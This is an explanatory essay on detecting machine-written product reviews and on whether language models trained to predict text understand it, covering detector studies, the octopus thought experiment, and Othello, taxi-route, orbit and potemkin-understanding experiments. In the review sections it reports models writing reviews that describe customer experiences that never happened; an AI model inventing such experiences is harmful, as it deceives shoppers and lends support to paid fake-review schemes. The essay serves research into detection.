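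In Schäfer's experiments, a detector's score depended heavily on its training text. After fine-tuning on part of the collection, RoBERTa, a pretrained model, scored 99.98% on the rest. (This score is also a form of F-score, averaged over human and machine-written texts.) It scored above 99% on reviews by three models not represented in its training data, even when the reviews were only 20 to 100 words long. But all of these reviews came from similar prompts, so the detector may have learned traces of the prompts. On an older collection of machine-written and human texts, its score fell to 41% for film reviews, 36% for news and 30% for Reddit posts. It still recognised all of the film reviews by ChatGPT and GPT-4, and did worst on older models and ones without training as chatbots, such as GPT-2. Training on all four kinds of text raised the score above 95% on each.

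#### Models as judges

General-purpose models used to be no better than people at telling machine-written reviews from human ones. Meng and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and o1, judge the same 50 reviews. The models' accuracy ranged from 36% to 50%. On average, they caught only 9% of the machine-written reviews, compared with 36% for people. Grok-3 labelled every review as real, and o1 accepted nearly all of its own as genuine. Meng and colleagues concluded that models are much better at generating reviews than at detecting them.

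That conclusion is probably out of date. Desai and colleagues tested 72 models on 860 documents, without training any of them for the task. GPT-4o correctly identified whether a person or a machine had written the prose 55% of the time, close to its 50% in Meng's test. GPT-5.2, from 2025, scored 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 94%. Mistaking human writing for machine writing had also become rare. In a larger test, Gemini 4 Carbon made that mistake on one of 9,687 English texts by people.

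These documents were essays, news, fiction, reviews of scientific papers and similar texts, and the wider collection averaged 751 words per document. A product review is less than a tenth as long, so it gives less evidence of whether a person or a machine wrote it. Nobody has published a repeat of Meng's test with the models of 2026 as judges, although it would take only 50 short reviews and a few minutes.

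### Experiences that nobody had

Even a perfect detector of machine-written prose wouldn't show whether a review describes a real experience. Unlike a customer, a model hasn't used the product, so it can only pass on the information it's given and make up the rest. The studies differ in how much information they gave their models.

| Study | What the model had to go on | What it had to make up |
|---|---|---|
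| Yao and colleagues | Its training reviews, with food words added later to suit the restaurant | The whole visit |
| Kovács, second experiment | Ten customers' reviews of the restaurant | A new visit |
| Meng and colleagues | The product's title, features, description and price | Everything about using it |
| Schäfer and colleagues | A summary of a customer's review in one or two sentences | The details |
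| Loke and GC | The first 20 words of a customer's review, its length and whether it was positive | Everything after the 20th word |

One of the samples from Yao's network begins "My family and I are huge fans of this place". In a subtler example from Schäfer's collection, a Claude model worked from a summary of a complaint about a car dealership that didn't answer calls and kept a customer waiting more than four days for a test drive. In the review it wrote, the customer finally gets through to an uninterested employee, gives up and buys elsewhere, despite having "had my heart set on that car". None of those details are in the summary, but they fit the complaint so well that a reader has no reason to question them.

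People also invent experiences in reviews, and businesses paid them to do so long before language models could write. Some customers use a product and then have a model describe what happened. Their reviews are more useful to someone choosing a blender than a paid reviewer's invented ones, but a detector of machine-written prose would flag the customers' reviews and pass the invented ones.

Desai and colleagues had models judge who had supplied a text's ideas, as well as who had written its prose. Fable 5.2 was right about the ideas 97% of the time. It credited a person with the ideas in 99% of texts that a model had written or reworded for them, and credited a model in 89% of texts that were entirely machine-made. The judges took precise factual and technical detail as a sign of human ideas. If this works for product reviews, it could help to separate real customers who had help with their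 writing from invented ones. But detail doesn't prove that a review reports real experience, since a model can invent it and a person may describe a real problem vaguely.

None of these studies checked whether the generated reviews described the product accurately. *PeReGrINE*, the benchmark built on Amazon reviews, comes closer because it scores the product description separately from the match to a user's style. A researcher could easily check a blender's wattage against the manufacturer's page. A generated claim that the blender leaked can't be checked because the customer is invented, but a researcher could compare how often leaks come up in a thousand generated reviews and a thousand real ones.

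## Whether learning to predict text amounts to understanding it

A model that writes about a made-up leaking blender may understand what a leak is, or it may only be putting words in the order customers do. Researchers disagree about which, partly because they use "understanding" to mean several things.

"Understanding" can mean several things. One is reference, the connection between words and the things they are about. When a customer writes "the blender leaked", the words refer to a particular machine, and they are true only if that machine leaked. Another is having an internal model, which here would represent the jug, the lid and the motor, change as the story goes on and affect what comes next. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines such a model as a representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data, a working definition on which recent research has converged.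 Teachers usually mean reliable use. A student who understands irony can define it, spot it in a new text and write an example. Some people also mean the conscious experience of a sentence making sense.

Referring to something, having a model of it and consciously experiencing it are different things, and one can occur without another. Someone who has only overheard the word "quark" can ask what quarks are, and so refer to them, without knowing anything else about them. A satellite navigation system has an excellent model of the streets and presumably no experience of them. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) holds that understanding language doesn't require consciousness. None of the experiments below measures conscious experience, so they can't settle whether a language model has any.

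### The argument from form

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only to predict text can't learn meaning, however much text it gets. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes or sounds, and meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language, above all what the speaker wants to get across. Understanding an expression means working out that intention from it. "The lid doesn't fit" has much the same conventional meaning wherever it appears, but a customer may write it to get a refund or to warn other buyers, and a reader has to work out which. Training text contains only forms, and Bender and Koller argue that nobody can learn a relation between two things from examples of just one of them.

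They illustrate this with a story about an octopus:

1. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable.
2. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A.
3. The octopus cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because replies only have to fit the conversation.
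4. A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out. The octopus can't connect "rope" or "coconut" with any object, so it can't build one. It answers "Cool idea, great job!", as B did to similar messages, and A supplies the meaning herself.
5. A bear attacks. A has some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to say.

Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and it answered: "You're not going to get away with this!"

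Bender and Koller also describe two shorter thought experiments. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, and then has to run a program. In the other, it trains on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are unfair, and use them to show that the training text lacks information the model would need to pass. In 2021, Bender and three other researchers called language models "stochastic parrots", which became the best-known slogan for this view.

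The argument combines a definition with a prediction that a system trained only on form will fail a sufficiently sensitive test. The bear was meant to be such a test, but current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks, since people have written a great deal about both. Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that enough text might let a system pass, and replied that people keep having new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But this assumes that a predictor can only memorise pairs, and the experiments on board games below are evidence against that.

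The definition is harder to test. Bender and Koller discuss translation programs that learn from separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples. They write that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If a defender can always respond this way, no test of performance could refute the claim.

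The argument also covers fewer systems than people often think. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from text combined with pictures, records of successful conversations, or programs paired with their outputs. Their argument applies directly to the 2017 review model, which trained only on the bytes of reviews, but not to today's chatbots, which developers also train on images and on people's ratings of their answers.

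### Meaning from other words, or from other speakers

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that a concept gets its meaning largely from its role among other concepts, and that meaning doesn't require a link to something outside language. On this view, much of the meaning of "blender" comes from its connections with motors, lids, smoothies and noise, and a model can learn those connections from text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as examples of concepts that people don't get directly from perception either.

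Bender and Koller answer that connections among words are only a kind of deeper syntax, which leaves out what people use language for. Piantadosi and Hill's theory also faces a different difficulty, because theories of this kind traditionally require sensitivity to inference as well, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes. A model has to place "blender" close to "mixer" and also infer from "I left the lid off" that the blender made a mess. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, then, whether a model grasps meaning depends on how reliably it draws such inferences, which researchers can test.

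Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen make a different reply in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). They accept that words need reference but deny that a speaker needs any contact with what the words refer to. People today can refer to Peano, a mathematician who died in 1932, because a chain of earlier speakers passed the name down to them. If a model is trained on what those speakers wrote, its words may refer in the same way. The octopus's "coconut" would then refer to coconuts, even though the octopus couldn't pick one out.

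This reply may well be right, but if it is, reference is so easy to achieve that it is little evidence of understanding. Someone who has merely overheard the word "quark" can also use it to refer to quarks. It is also debatable whether a model takes part in a community's use of words or only reproduces the results.

Neither pair of researchers disputes that text contains only form. Piantadosi and Hill reject the claim that meaning needs anything else, and Mandelkern and Linzen reject the claim that each speaker must personally connect words to what they refer to. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2022 survey in which about half of language technology researchers thought that text alone could give a model some real understanding of language. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist, argued in 2023 that thought experiments can't settle the question and that researchers should examine what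 models represent internally.

### What it takes to predict the end of a review

The opposing argument is that text comes from people describing a world, so a program that predicts text well enough must model that world, or at least the people describing it. The usual example is a detective novel that stops just before the detective names the murderer, where only someone who has followed the plot can predict the next word.

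Predicting how a product review ends is a more modest test of understanding. Suppose a review reads: "I bought this blender to replace one that burned out after a year. It came with a cracked lid, but the seller sent another within two days. Since March it has crushed ice every morning and never leaked." The next sentence, which ends the review, might be "I'd buy it again" or "I'm sending it back".

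A program that counts negative words in this blender review finds "burned out", "cracked" and "leaked", and predicts a complaint. To predict better, a model has to recognize that a different blender burned out, that the new lid solved the problem and that "never leaked" is praise. It also has to connect months of daily use with satisfaction. A model can do this without physical experience of blenders, but it has to keep track of which of the two blenders and two lids each statement describes.

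Following the story lowers a model's loss only slightly. Suppose the word-counting program gives a favourable ending a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 2 bits, and a model that follows the story gives it 7/8, for a loss of 0.2 bits. At the 2017 model's rate of 1.12 bits per byte, a review of average length has a total loss of about 519 bits, so following the story reduces the total by about a third of one percent. Training does push a model towards understanding in this sense, but a model can have a good average loss without it. Many reviews also end with "Highly recommend!", which a model can predict from the tone of the earlier sentences alone.

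Models track tone. The 2017 network had its sentiment unit, and *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports a single direction for sentiment in newer transformers. When the researchers removed that direction, a model classifying sentences from film reviews lost 76% of its accuracy above chance, so the model does use the direction. But detecting that a customer is annoyed is only a small part of understanding why.

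Some endings depend on facts that the earlier text doesn't contain. If the last sentence of a blender review reports whether the blades are still sharp, even a perfect predictor can only give the odds. A model could learn from millions of reviews how often blades go blunt and still not know whether this blender's blades did.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, prove a version of the claim for simple worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If a model allows exactly the legal next steps in every situation, it can produce exactly the sequences that the world allows. But a model that is only nearly right may have learned almost nothing about the world. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the grid is full. A program that picks a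 column at random and keeps no record of the game makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Language models are never exactly right, so researchers have to find out case by case what each model has learned.

### A board inside an Othello model

The best-known evidence for an internal model comes from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which uses Othello, a two-player game played on an eight-by-eight board. Each move places a disc that traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A single move can flip many discs, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which player holds each square.

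Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares such as "E3", and the model was given neither the rules nor a picture of the board. After training, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorising games alone doesn't explain this, because a version trained on games with only three of the four possible opening moves still erred only 0.02% of the time on a test set that included games with the fourth.

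They then trained a probe, a small separate program, to predict the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with more than 25% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

A probe might work out part of the board itself, so Li and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity until the probe's output changed for one square, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 if they had not changed. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. The model was therefore using its representation of the board to predict moves.

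Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model's representation of the board was simpler than it had looked. The model records squares as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. When squares were labelled this way, a probe that only computes weighted sums classified 99.6% of them correctly, and adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's activity was enough to switch a square's recorded owner. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites later work that found such representations even in a one-layer transformer.

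The model seems to combine a real internal representation of the board with shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in a game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier stage of the computation than the complete board does. With few empty squares left, simpler clues may be enough to identify the legal moves.

Training data also makes a large difference. Li and colleagues trained a second model on about 112,000 championship games. It made illegal moves 5% of the time, and the probe's lowest error rate was about 9% of squares. When Vafa and colleagues forced unexpected moves on the two models, the one trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly, while the championship model failed immediately. There were far fewer championship games than random ones, but they also covered only the positions that good players reach.

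### Taxi routes and the map of Manhattan

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on lists of turns for taxi journeys through Manhattan. Each list started with an origin and a destination. Almost every turn the models predicted was legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

They then drew the street map that one model's routes implied. Some of its streets pointed in impossible directions, and others would have to pass above neighbouring streets. As a check, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, and the map implied by those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

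In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the models and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random walks, which had produced that map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from that model's internal activity when the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the activity to move the taxi to another intersection, the model usually chose the right turn from the new place. They also found what they call a goal compass, which encodes the direction of the destination.

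The model had a good map but failed when it lost track of its position. It represents thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns. When a long journey was still far from its destination, which was rare in training, the signal for the true position weakened and the signal for a wrong intersection could override it. Strengthening the correct signal after each move raised the share of journeys without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

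The models trained on shortest routes did much worse. In the table, a forced detour means replacing the model's choice with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability.

| Training routes | Training tokens | Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns | Intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million | 6% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, with street lengths varied to imitate traffic | 1.7 billion | 4% | 17.1% |
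| Random | 4.7 billion | 100% | 99.6% |

The amount of text probably isn't the main cause, because 14 times as many tokens hardly helped the second model. The choice of routes may matter more, since training on only the best routes leaves out the streets off them. The models hold some information about position. A probe that Vafa and colleagues trained identified the current intersection 91% of the time even for the shortest-route model, perhaps because many journeys pass through the same busy places. But the model that found nearly perfect routes had only a patchy map, which is the clearest evidence here that excellent prediction doesn't require a good internal model.

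Reviews resemble the shortest routes more than the random ones. Customers write about the few things that usually matter, in a fairly standard order, and rarely describe, for example, what happens if you put the lid on upside down. A model trained only on reviews might write ordinary ones very well but make mistakes when something unusual happens to the blender.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

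In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of simulated planetary orbits to study what a model can do with what it has learned. The model predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect match.

Newton's law of gravitation explains those orbits and also gives the force on each planet. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict this force using 1% of the true values for our solar system, and its predictions were poor. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a formula-searching program to find the law that the model's predictions followed. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all nonsensical, and three of them left out distance. A comparison program given the true masses, positions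 and speeds recovered Newton's law every time.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring positions were therefore no more related in the model than two random words. Even after training, the model's internal map of space was too imprecise to give the accurate distances needed to calculate gravity.

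Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on plain coordinates, with some noise added so that the models learned to correct small errors. What these models learned depended on how many past positions they could use:

| Past positions available | How well the force could be read from the model (R²) | How well the shape of the orbit could be read (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

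A model given two positions of a planet had to calculate the sun's pull, as Newton did. Given a hundred, it could fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve, as Kepler did before Newton, and this gave better predictions.

Liu and colleagues call this curve-fitting and don't count it as scientific understanding. That seems too harsh, since planets do move in ellipses. The model had learned a true description, though one that is useless for working out how fast an apple falls. Their experiment used simpler data than the original, so the 2025 model may not have learned ellipses. But it shows that training a model to predict favours the description that predicts best, which may not be the one that explains most. For a model trained on reviews, that could well be a description of how customers talk about blenders rather than of how blenders work.

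### Defining a concept and using it

Researchers use games, streets and planets because they have exact rules. Most concepts in ordinary language don't, so it is harder to say what a correct internal model of them would be. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether models could use concepts reliably. A person who can define a haiku can generally recognise one. If this isn't true of models, their scores on exams designed for people may overstate what they understand. Mancoridis and colleagues call this false appearance potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

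"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to write an example of it, and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They were wrong about 27% of the time when judging whether something was an example, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't.

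These failures are hard to explain if defining rhyme correctly shows that a model understands it. They are less surprising if a model learns to define rhyme from the many texts that define it, and learns to produce rhymes separately. Tokens make rhyming especially difficult, because a model receives words as numbered pieces rather than as sounds.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understand a concept wouldn't make such mistakes, but they support this only with examples of the models' failures and give no scores from people who took the same tests. Many students can define a Nash equilibrium but fail to construct a game with the required features. Without human scores, it is unclear how much of the 40% is specific to models.

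The earlier paper on taxi routes includes a similar result. Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers for the two sets about which further clues were allowed. On a measure of this consistency, where a consistent solver would score 1, GPT-4 scored 0.21 and the best model scored 0.53.

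Both studies used models that are now old, and their failure rates shouldn't be applied to the models of late 2026. Even among the models in the 2025 study, inconsistency varied a great deal. Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later judge what they had written. On a scale where 1 is no better than guessing, inconsistency was 0.64 for GPT-4o, but 0.03 for o3-mini and 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1, which both reason step by step before answering. Yet R1 often misapplied the concepts when editing examples, and its 52% failure rate on that task was one of the two highest.

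In some of the failures that researchers described in 2026, the model had a representation but failed to use it properly, as when the taxi model lost its place on a good map. Beckmann and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Michael Lepori and others in which language models formed a suitable representation from their prompt but sometimes failed to use it. A model with this problem could write a blender review in which it represents the motor as burned out but still describes making a smoothie the next day.

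### What AI mathematics adds

The mathematics of 2026 is the strongest evidence against the idea that models only recombine familiar phrases. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) reports that Alpöge found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof was new, and it is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. The Lean community certified it.

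Alpöge guided the approach, so the proof isn't the model's work alone. A result from the same week involved less human help. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), three computer scientists published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, and wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". By the standard of reliable use, it is hard to deny that a system that does this understands much mathematics.

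But after pretraining, the developers of these systems also used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model therefore gets feedback from outside the text when it is wrong, which Bender and Koller's octopus never had. Pretraining presumably supplied most of the mathematical knowledge that the later training built on, but no one can tell from the finished proofs how much understanding prediction alone would have produced.

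Mathematics is also the subject in which reference to the physical world matters least. A prime number has no physical properties, and its relations to other numbers are all there is to know about it, so Piantadosi and Hill's account of meaning fits such concepts very well. Someone who accepts that Claude understands primes can still doubt that it understands what burnt plastic smells like, or why a customer would mention the smell.

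### Whether needing so much data is a sign of not understanding

A learner that needs 82 million reviews may still have understood them, because how someone acquires a skill is a separate matter from what the skill consists of. If one person takes two years to learn Spanish and another takes ten, we judge their Spanish by how they speak it.

The Othello model, for example, was an extremely inefficient learner. It trained on 20 million games, containing up to 1.2 billion moves, while a person can learn the rules in a few minutes. It still ended up with a nearly perfect representation of the board, which it used to choose its moves. The program that drops discs at random, by contrast, understands nothing, yet it needs no data and is right more than 99% of the time.

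The more text a model has processed, the weaker a good answer is as evidence of understanding, because the text is more likely to have contained that answer. A child who explains why a blender needs a lid has probably worked it out, whereas a model may have processed the explanation many times. Researchers can deal with this by testing models on material that the training text can't have contained, as Li and colleagues did when they removed a quarter of the possible games from the training data.

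Slow learning after the initial training is stronger evidence that a model lacks understanding. People who understand something can usually apply it to a related problem with little further practice, and Vafa and colleagues based their 2025 test on this idea. The orbit model failed because it couldn't infer the law of force from a few examples of forces, even after training on 20 billion tokens of orbits.

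Researchers tried the same approach with Othello. They gave each board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned models on a small number of examples, and checked whether a model gave the same answer for different sequences of moves that led to the same board. A transformer already trained on Othello gave matching answers 70.3% of the time, compared with 70.8% for one that started from random parameters. The earlier training had not made the model better at using the board for a new task, although the model almost always played legal moves. It tended to treat boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, which is all that predicting the next move requires.

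The number of reviews the 2017 model trained on, 82 million, is weak evidence of whether it understood what it wrote. Its samples are better evidence. Several drift from one product to another, which means the model lost track of what it was describing, regardless of how many reviews it trained on.
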